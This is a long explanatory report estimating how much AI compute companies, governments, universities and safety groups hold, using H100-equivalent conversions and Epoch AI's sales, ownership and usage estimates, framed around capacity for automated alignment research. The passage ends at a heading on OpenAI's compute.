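# Who holds the world's AI compute: estimates for companies, governments and universities, and what they imply for automated alignment research

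## What is counted, and why it matters for alignment research

AI compute is the processing power for building and running artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips (also called accelerators), such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. A handful of large companies own most of these chips, while governments, universities and independent research groups own or rent far fewer. Who holds the chips matters for AI safety because AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, and they need chips to do it.

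Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended. It includes training methods that discourage deception, tests for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In automated alignment research, AI agents do this work. Agents are models that pursue a task on their own by writing code, running it, reading the result and choosing what to try next.

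### What an AI chip does

A running AI model mostly multiplies and adds very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), counting each multiplication or addition as one operation. Speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, halving the precision doubles the speed as a rough rule, and developers have moved from 32 bits down to 8 or even 4. At full load, one chip uses roughly a kilowatt of electricity, comparable to a microwave oven.

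Developers use chips for training, experiments and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Training the biggest models takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea, such as whether a new training method makes a small model more honest. Training and experiments together make up R&D compute. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer or an agent's next step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D had the larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

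### Why compute may limit research

A laboratory with human researchers can run short of either staff or computers. An AI agent runs on inference, so it uses chip time for its own work as well as for the experiments it starts, and a shortage of compute also limits the number of researchers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, rates systems by agents per megawatt, the number of agents that can work simultaneously at an acceptable speed for each megawatt of power. An organisation that wants twice as many artificial researchers therefore needs roughly twice the inference capacity, plus more compute for their experiments.

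The extent to which compute limits automated alignment research is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls the growth of R&D compute a "crucial ingredient" in the improvement of AI capabilities, and its *AI Chip Sales* describes the stock of chips as a key factor in the field's ability to do research. Both remarks concern AI research in general, and alignment work varies more in how much compute it needs. A theoretical argument needs few experiments, so the agent's own inference would use most of the compute. Retraining a large model to see whether a safety method survives could use far more chips than running the agent that proposed the test. If people must check what the agents produce, their time may limit the research before chips do. An organisation's compute is best read as an upper limit on the automated alignment research it could do, and it may choose to do none.

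### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips by number alone would put a chip from 2020 on a par with one several times faster. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a fraction or multiple of one reference chip, the Nvidia H100, and add up the results. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

**H100e = (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + …) ÷ 1,979**

Here n is the number of chips of one type, and p is that type's peak speed in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second. The divisor is the H100's peak speed. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit operations because the major laboratories now use them widely for training and inference.

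A chip's "dense" speed is its speed without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros in a regular pattern. Chipmakers often also advertise the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity and half that without, so the dense figure is 1,979 trillion. The same data sheet also lists 1,979 trillion as the chip's 16-bit speed with sparsity, so the two are easy to confuse.

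The older A100 doesn't support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format, but it does support INT8, which stores whole numbers, and Epoch AI accepts either. The formula uses a chip's 16-bit speed only if the chip has no 8-bit format. Nvidia lists the A100 at 624 trillion dense INT8 operations per second, so one A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or 0.315 H100e.

Take an invented fleet of 10,000 chips, with totals rounded to the nearest ten:

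| Chip | Number | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,000 | 624 (INT8) | 0.315 | 1,260 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | 1,979 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,000 | about 5,000 | 2.53 | 2,530 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2,000 | 1,299 | 0.656 | 1,310 |
| Google TPUv7 | 1,000 | about 4,600 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| **Whole fleet** | **10,000** | | **0.94 on average** | **9,400** |

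The A100s make up 40% of the chips but 13% of the compute, while the GB200s and TPUv7s together make up 20% of the chips and just over half of the compute.

Most mistakes with the formula come from copying the wrong line of a data sheet. Entering the A100's sparse speed of 1,248 doubles its rating and makes this fleet 13% too large. Dividing the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 by the H100's 8-bit speed halves the rating and makes the fleet 630 H100e too small. Both mistakes can be caught by comparing the two chips at 16 bits without sparsity, which gives 312 ÷ 990, again 0.315. The 8-bit and 16-bit ratios should nearly always agree, because a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the bit width falls.

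Product names can also be ambiguous. The H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card, which Nvidia rates at 1,513 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.76 H100e. "GB200" can mean a module that joins one ordinary processor to two GPUs, but the 2.53 in the table is for each GPU, so 1,000 GB200 modules are worth about 5,060 H100e. A B200, the same GPU sold on its own, is worth about 2.3 H100e, because Epoch AI rates the GPU in a GB200 10% higher.

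Even a correct total measures only the chips' rated performance. Chips with the same rating differ in memory and in how well their software works. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, and it is a poor guide to how many agents a fleet can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Owner, renter, user and country

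An AI chip can be attributed to its owner, its renter, its user or the country it is in. The owner is the organisation that controls the hardware. The renter pays the owner for time on it. The user is the organisation whose research, training or products run on it. The country is where the chip is physically located.

Amazon's data centre campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how the answers differ. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running there in late December 2025, or roughly 470,000 H100e by the formula. Amazon owns the chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents them and is the only user or by far the main one, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A table of owners therefore lists all the chips under Amazon, while a table of users lists them under Anthropic, so adding Amazon's figure from the first table to Anthropic's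 from the second counts the campus twice.

The organisation that owns or rents chips is not always the one that uses them. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that deal mainly in AI chips, and then rents them out to its own customers. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models on chips that Google owns. But Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents some to outsiders, so its total is a poor measure of what DeepMind can use. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents chips to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

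Compute is hardest to attribute when customers reach a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's compute. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI does not pay for, and before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves those chips out. Including or excluding such chips could change either company's total by 10–25%. For research capacity, who controls the chips matters more than whose total includes them, since a developer may be unable to switch them from serving customers to running experiments.

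A safety group that pays to run its agents on Claude neither owns nor rents a chip, so Anthropic is still the user in a count of hardware. The group buys agent-hours, the hours of work its agents do. An estimator comparing research capacity has to credit those hours to the group and subtract them from what Anthropic could supply.

The location of AI compute is also distinct from its ownership and use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the machines it covered and China 15%, but warns that many of these systems are open to remote users elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the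 total at the end of 2025. The three figures for China cover different periods and different sets of machines. The lowest omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at around 660,000 H100e, perhaps a third of all the compute in China. None of the three includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Four sectors

One sector can own a chip that another uses, so the sector labels below apply to organisations rather than to chips.

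| Sector | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Companies | Hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), neoclouds such as CoreWeave, frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and other firms that buy or rent AI chips |
| Governments | Ministries, public agencies and state laboratories, including public bodies that test AI models |
| Universities | Universities and the computing centres they run |
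| Independent safety organisations | Non-profits and small research groups outside the other three sectors whose main work is AI safety, such as METR and Redwood Research |

Safety researchers employed by a frontier developer count under companies, and an alignment group in a computer science department counts under universities. The UK's AI Security Institute counts under governments because it is part of the British government, even if its work closely resembles that of the independent groups.

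Some labels in the data make state ownership look larger than it is. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for projects supported by governments outside the United States, and these projects made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of that hardware, so most of it should be counted as company-owned. The category "China" in Epoch AI's ownership data means buyers based in mainland China, not the Chinese state.

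Computers at the US national laboratories are hard to classify as government or university compute, because the government owns and controls them but university teams can win time on them. Joint ventures raise a similar problem among companies. For example, outside investors will own part of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. The practical approach, which Epoch AI follows, is to assign the chips to the technology company that controls them.

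### From chips to hours of research

Getting from chip sales to research capacity takes a chain of estimates, each of which inherits the errors of the ones before it.

1. Count the AI chips that the main designers have sold, and convert them to H100e.
2. Assign the chips to owners, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and evidence from individual data centres.
3. Remove chips that are not yet running, and work out who uses the rest.
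4. Estimate what governments and universities have from their own inventories. Nvidia's sales already include the chips in a national laboratory, so these machines should come out of the unassigned remainder of the sales total and not be added on top.
5. Estimate what independent safety organisations rent, and what others give them.
6. Convert each sector's compute into agent-hours. This means multiplying it by the share that goes to alignment and dividing by the compute that one working agent ties up, experiments included.
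7. Compare the sectors, with a range for each. The customary range is the 90% interval, which the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reports give a fairly good estimate of the first step. For the third, Epoch AI has to infer most developers' compute from their electricity capacity or spending, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

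## Counting the chips and assigning them to owners

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from the sellers' accounts. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the main designers have sold since 2022, in its AI Chip Sales dataset, and then divides those chips among the buyers in its AI Chip Owners dataset. If the estimate of Nvidia's sales is 10% too high, the estimates of most buyers' Nvidia holdings are also about 10% too high, although their estimated shares of the chips hardly change.

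### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips they sell. The basic calculation is:

**chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price of the chip**

Epoch AI used a simple version of this method in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre division earned $111 billion in revenue over the ten quarters to July 2024, about $90 billion of it from AI chips. Epoch AI treated every chip from 2022 as an A100 costing $10,000–15,000 and every later one as an H100 costing $20,000–40,000, which gave roughly 3 million H100e. Epoch AI's more detailed table from January 2026 adds up to about 2.9 million for the same months, so the simplifications caused little error.

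The current version works quarter by quarter and chip by chip. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data sets out these steps:

1. Take the "compute" revenue that Nvidia reports within its data-centre division, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say about each product when they present quarterly results.
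3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.
4. Convert the chips to H100e.

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the 90% interval. For the first quarter of 2025, the estimate for Nvidia's B200 was 521,000 chips, with an interval of 444,000 to 609,000. Adding up many quarters does not reduce this uncertainty much, because a wrong price assumption tends to shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

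The estimated number of Nvidia Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) depends on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to these chips, which works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion outside China. That matches the $25,000 price but not Epoch AI's revenue figure, though both of Huang's numbers look rounded.

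Such disclosures are the best check on the first stage. Huang also gave a figure of 6 million GPUs for Blackwell, the next generation. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so this meant 3 million chips in the usual sense.

| Sales outside China to October 2025 | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million |
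| Both, at 2.53 H100e per Blackwell | 11.6 million H100e | 10.7 million H100e |

The model counts 15% too few Blackwells, but the overall gap in H100e is only 7%. The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in January 2026 the team fixed a coding error that had made Nvidia's prices too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions to compensate. The Blackwell comparison, where the model does somewhat worse, is therefore the more independent test.

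Estimates for other chipmakers rely on different evidence. Google does not sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, but it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, including around $13 billion from custom processors. Google probably paid about $12 billion of that $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of making it and Broadcom's profit margin. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500.

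A correct count of TPUs can still lead to a wrong estimate of their compute. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when each TPU generation entered production. This raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5% but its estimate of their compute by 36%, because it now assigned more of the chips to faster generations.

The estimate for Amazon was further off. Epoch AI first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by scaling up from two data-centre campuses built for Anthropic. This method is reliable only if the campuses' share of all Trainium2 chips is known, and Epoch AI had to guess it. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total but a large part of Amazon's own chips.

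AMD's AI chips are hard to count, mainly because the company reports them together with ordinary server processors. Epoch AI starts from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on analysts, most of whom put 2025 shipments of Ascend chips at 700,000 to 800,000. It settled on 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, perhaps because it covered only chips made entirely in China.

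The dataset leaves out chips from Intel and several start-ups, as well as those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

Every leading AI chip needs silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so chip counts can also be checked against the supply of these components. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates calculates how much of each the counted chips would have used and compares that with what suppliers produced, after adjusting for manufacturing time and unsold stock. If the chips would have needed more memory than suppliers made, the count is too high.

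### The world total and its growth

By the end of 2025, the designers in the dataset had sold about 20 million H100e since 2022, more than half of them in 2025. This is the latest complete total. Epoch AI's first published figure, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was lower, at just over 15 million, partly because Nvidia had then reported results only through October 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute sold each quarter was doubling every nine months as of October 2026, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, at roughly sixfold. An older Epoch AI estimate, still cited, gives 3.3-fold growth a year and a doubling time of seven months. It covers the period since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

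A rough total for 2026 follows from these figures. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, which add up to 4.5 million H100e. If sales double every nine months, each quarter is 26% larger than the one before:

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (million H100e) | Sold since 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (estimate) | 4.5 | 20 |
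| Q1 2026 (projection) | 5.7 | 26 |
| Q2 2026 (projection) | 7.2 | 33 |
| Q3 2026 (projection) | 9.0 | 42 |
| Q4 2026 (projection) | 11.4 | 53 |

Broadcom's TPU shipments provide a check on the projection. They came to 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so the trend would give 1.95 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates 2 million for that quarter. But shipments in the second quarter were only half that, well below the trend, so the projected totals may be too high for the first half of the year.

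Growth may also be slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. If quarterly sales do not pick up once Rubin ships in volume, the nine-month doubling time is probably out of date.

### Sold chips and running chips

Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to build and ship the server, and the buyer has to install it in a data centre with enough power before the chips can be used for research. Deployment lag is the time from Nvidia's delivery to that installation.

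To allow for the lag, count only what had been sold one lag earlier:

- With no lag, all 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.
- With a lag of one quarter, the 4.5 million sold in the fourth quarter were not yet running, which leaves about 16 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* uses this figure.
- With a lag of two quarters, the third quarter's sales of nearly 4 million also drop out, which leaves about 12 million.

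The lag matters this much because the stock of chips is growing fast. With sales doubling every nine months, about 79% of the chips sold to date are running if the lag is one quarter, and about 63% if it is two quarters.

One way to measure the lag is to compare the date when Nvidia first books revenue from a new chip with the date when customers can rent it. Nvidia's first substantial B200 sales came in the last quarter of 2024, and the cloud company CoreWeave made the chips generally available in February 2025. B300 sales began in the second quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave deployed the chip in July. Both cases suggest a lag of about one quarter. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave had cut its lag to about five weeks by the end of 2025, because leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle had become too expensive. CoreWeave may be faster than most buyers, but the evidence favours 16 million over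 12 million.

The correction applies only to figures that come from sales. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from data centres that are already running, so subtracting a lag there would remove some chips twice.

The dataset also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, but for now the effect is small. All the chips sold in 2022 come to less than 0.3 million H100e, so removing them all would lower the total by under 2%.

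### Who buys Nvidia's chips

The second stage, assigning chips to owners, is easy for chips that a company designs for itself. Google owned essentially all TPUs until the end of 2025, and Amazon owns its Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips, which make up around 65% of the total, are harder to assign.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data begins with Nvidia's own remarks. For several quarters up to July 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half, and its finance chief described them as the top five, which adds Meta. With Meta included, the earlier share would have been about 60%, so the five companies' combined share fell.

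Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and some of these customers are server makers that build machines for others. Epoch AI assumes that the half of revenue Nvidia attributes to hyperscalers includes both direct and indirect purchases. Hyperscalers could hardly reach that share through direct orders alone, because so many chips pass through server makers.

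To divide that half among the companies, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia:

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
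| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

The Bloomberg figures are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips, while Nvidia's "half" is a share of data-centre revenue alone. Data centres made up about 88% of the total in 2024, so Meta's average share across the analysts' estimates rises from 9.5% to about 11% (9.5 ÷ 0.88). Without this adjustment, every hyperscaler's share would be about an eighth too small. Omdia's chip counts are well below Epoch AI's own, so Epoch AI uses only Omdia's proportions between companies.

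The analysts' figures stop in early 2025. For the rest of that year, Epoch AI adjusted the shares until they roughly matched Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. The four cloud companies' rounded shares in the table add up to 46–47%, a little below Nvidia's "approximately 50%", so one or more of these shares may be slightly low.

Meta's capital spending, which covers buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, was $72 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was around $200 billion. If Meta accounted for 11% of that revenue, its share would be $22 billion, or 31% of its capital spending. According to Epoch AI, this would mean that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending had shrunk during an AI building boom, which seems unlikely. A 13% share would be $26 billion, or 36% of Meta's capital spending, a small rise over the year before. However, a separate model built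 up from capital spending put Meta at 11% and Microsoft at 18%.

This check is less useful for Google, which spends heavily on its own chips, and Amazon, which also builds warehouses, but it is fairly useful for Oracle. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, and the company says the "vast majority" goes on equipment because it leases its buildings. Epoch AI therefore attributes 7–8% of Nvidia's sales to Oracle, rather than the 6% that the spending ratio alone would suggest.

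The 7–8% share can also be checked against a large data centre. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 H100e were installed at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI. It is plausible that Oracle put half of its new chips in its largest site. If Abilene alone had held 600,000, the estimated share would have been too low.

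### Correcting for discounts

Hyperscalers buy in bulk and pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that they pay about 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do.

Let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount. If other customers pay a price *P*, hyperscalers pay *P*(1 − *d*), and the average price is *P*(1 − *hd*). Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the correction:

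**correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)**

With *h* = 0.5, the two ends of the reported range give:

- for *d* = 0.05, 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- for *d* = 0.10, 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

Half of the revenue therefore buys between 51% and 53% of the chips. In this formula, *h* is a share of chips, while Nvidia discloses a share of revenue, but the difference only affects the third decimal place. The uncertainty about individual customers matters more. Raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% increases its chip count by 18%, several times the effect of the discount.

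Epoch AI applies the corrected shares only to chips that Nvidia did not design for China, because American hyperscalers have no use for the slower Chinese versions. The H20, one such chip, sold for about $12,000 but provides only 0.15 H100e. Dividing all of Nvidia's compute by revenue share would therefore overestimate how much Chinese buyers have and underestimate how much the hyperscalers have.

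### CoreWeave, counted from its megawatts

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and it publishes enough about its electricity capacity to allow a different method. At the end of 2023 it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW). A year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. The difference gives the power that each new chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

**290 MW ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip**

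Nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s. Epoch AI separately estimates 1,454 watts per chip, based on the power rating of an H100 server. The close match supports the assumption that CoreWeave's megawatt figures refer to IT power, without cooling.

In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity but not its number of chips. It added 490 MW during the year, more than half of it in the last quarter. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, after a short lag, and allows 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300. At an average of about 2,000 watts per chip, 490 MW would power 245,000 chips, and the full model gives about 247,000. Adding the older chips brings the estimate to 497,000 chips running at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

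Revenue offers a way to test this. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell chip for $3, and that customers use 80% of the available hours. The 249,000 older chips would then earn 249,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 × 0.8, or about $3.5 billion a year. Adding the Blackwells as they came online brings the total to $4.93 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Errors in the fleet size and the rents could still cancel out, since a fleet 10% smaller at rents 10% higher would earn nearly the same.

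Epoch AI's other check is less convincing. It multiplies Stargate Abilene's 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power by CoreWeave's 850 MW to get 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the estimate. But Abilene uses Blackwell chips, while 360 MW of CoreWeave's capacity mainly powers older ones. Applying Abilene's ratio only to the 490 MW added in 2025, and counting the older chips as 250,000 H100e, gives about 670,000 H100e, 14% below the estimate. The 90% interval is probably too narrow.

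CoreWeave also owned chips that were still waiting for power. Epoch AI includes them in its ownership total of 852,000 H100e, or about 520,000 chips. It gives the number waiting as 79,000 GPUs, but adding those to the other 497,000 would make 576,000, which is more than the total. The available power also suggests a smaller number, since about 40% of the 145–200 MW expected in early 2026 would support only 26,000 to 36,000 chips. The 79,000 makes sense as H100e, so the unit is probably mislabelled, and the ownership total still holds.

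### What each company owns

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100e, of which almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) are TPUs.

Approximate figures for the other four follow from the shares above. For Microsoft, the calculation starts with Nvidia's 65% of the world total, which is about 13 million H100e, or 12.6 million without Nvidia's official sales to China. Multiplying the 12.6 million by Microsoft's 21% and a discount correction of 1.04 gives 2.75 million. Microsoft also bought perhaps 30% of AMD's main AI chips, which adds about 0.3 million.

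| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | published estimate |
| Microsoft | about 3 million | 15% | worked out from purchase shares |
| Meta | about 2 million | 10% | worked out from purchase shares |
| Amazon | about 2 million | 10% | worked out from purchase shares and Trainium |
| Oracle | about 1 million | 5% | worked out from purchase shares |
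| **Five hyperscalers** | **about 14.2 million** | **71%** | **published estimate** |
| Chinese companies | about 1.2 million | 6% | published estimate, without smuggling |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% | published estimate |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% | published estimate |
| All others | about 3.2 million | 16% | remainder |

The five separate figures add up to 13 million, not 14.2 million, so each figure calculated from purchase shares could be several hundred thousand too low.

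These totals include chips that the owners rent out, so they don't show how much of Google's or Meta's fleet goes to its own AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns against reading too much into overlapping intervals. The intervals for two companies' Nvidia holdings may overlap simply because Nvidia's total sales are uncertain. If the true total were higher, both would own more, and their order might not change.

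Older posts give lower shares for the hyperscalers. In one, Epoch AI says the five own "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The 60% may just be 63% rounded, but the gap between two-thirds and 71% is too large to come from rounding or from one more quarter of data. To rise from two-thirds to 71% during the last quarter of 2025, the hyperscalers would have had to take about 86% of all the compute sold. Nvidia, which supplied most of it, put their share of its revenue at only slightly over half. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in Epoch AI's estimates or coverage. The trend is best measured with both figures from the same version, because comparing the old 60% with the new 71% would exaggerate the rise.

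The 71% is also the latest figure available, because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final, and has published no split since. The share could have risen or fallen since then. Nvidia said other customers were driving its growth in the quarter to January 2026, while shipments of Google's TPUs rose sharply later in the year.

Google no longer owns all of those TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of them, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive on deliveries for Anthropic. Broadcom planned to deliver one gigawatt in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, the old rule of assigning every TPU to Google would wrongly credit it with 1.4 million H100e.

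### The unassigned chips

About 3.2 million H100e belong to owners that the dataset does not name individually. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may hold most of this. The rest belongs to ordinary companies, governments, universities and many sovereign AI projects. Tesla is one of the few owners in this group to have published a figure. It reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025 but did not explain how it converted its chips to H100 equivalents.

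This group's share is a remainder, so errors in the other shares carry over into it. If the hyperscalers owned 75% rather than 71%, the group would shrink by a quarter. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating what any one kind of small owner has.

One way to test the estimated size of this group is to add up its likely members. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for chips, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100e. Together with Tesla, they account for less than a third of the group's total. Smuggled chips might account for another 0.3 to 1.6 million. The rest, at least 0.6 million and possibly 2 million or more, would have to belong to Asian and Middle Eastern cloud companies, other businesses and public bodies. If a careful search failed to find that many chips, either the estimate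 of Nvidia's sales would be too high or the estimate of the hyperscalers' share would be too low.

### China

Epoch AI does not divide Chinese holdings among individual companies. The three main parts of its total add up to roughly 1.15 million H100e: about 400,000 from Nvidia chips bought through official channels, about 710,000 from Huawei chips, and a small number from AMD chips. The newsletter post *Weekly* cites a New York Times figure of 1.16 million for the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Despite this almost fivefold growth, China's share of the world total fell because others bought even more.

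The Huawei estimate rests on analysts' shipment figures and on the assumption that Huawei sold everything it made. Data centres offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That equals 11% of the Huawei compute in the dataset at the end of 2025. If a handful of such sites together held more Ascend chips than Huawei had supposedly made, the shipment estimates would be too low. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as Chinese companies officially owned a year earlier.

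Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips totaling between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. Adding them to the official total raises China's share from about 6% to between 7% and 14%. The world total stays the same, because Nvidia already counted these chips as sales to other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that they came from the unassigned group, since most seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. If some came from a hyperscaler's order instead, that hyperscaler's figure would be too high.

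China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100e. That is less than half of the low estimate, so other routes would have to account for the rest. There is some evidence of other routes. A 2026 US indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. A Singaporean cloud company allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. Comparing orders with installed chips is probably the most direct test of the estimate, but it requires access to the data centres.

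None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The range is wide because cloud companies do not disclose their customers.

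## Finding out who uses the chips

Chip ownership is a poor guide to which organisations can do AI research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but its AI laboratory probably had little more than half as much as OpenAI, because Meta used much of its compute for advertising and content recommendation.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset covers the five developers that Epoch believes have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The dataset counts a chip as used by a developer if it is operational and available to that developer, so a rented chip counts even while idle. It does not yet include Chinese developers or the teams that build models at Microsoft and Amazon.

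### OpenAI, from gigawatts to chips

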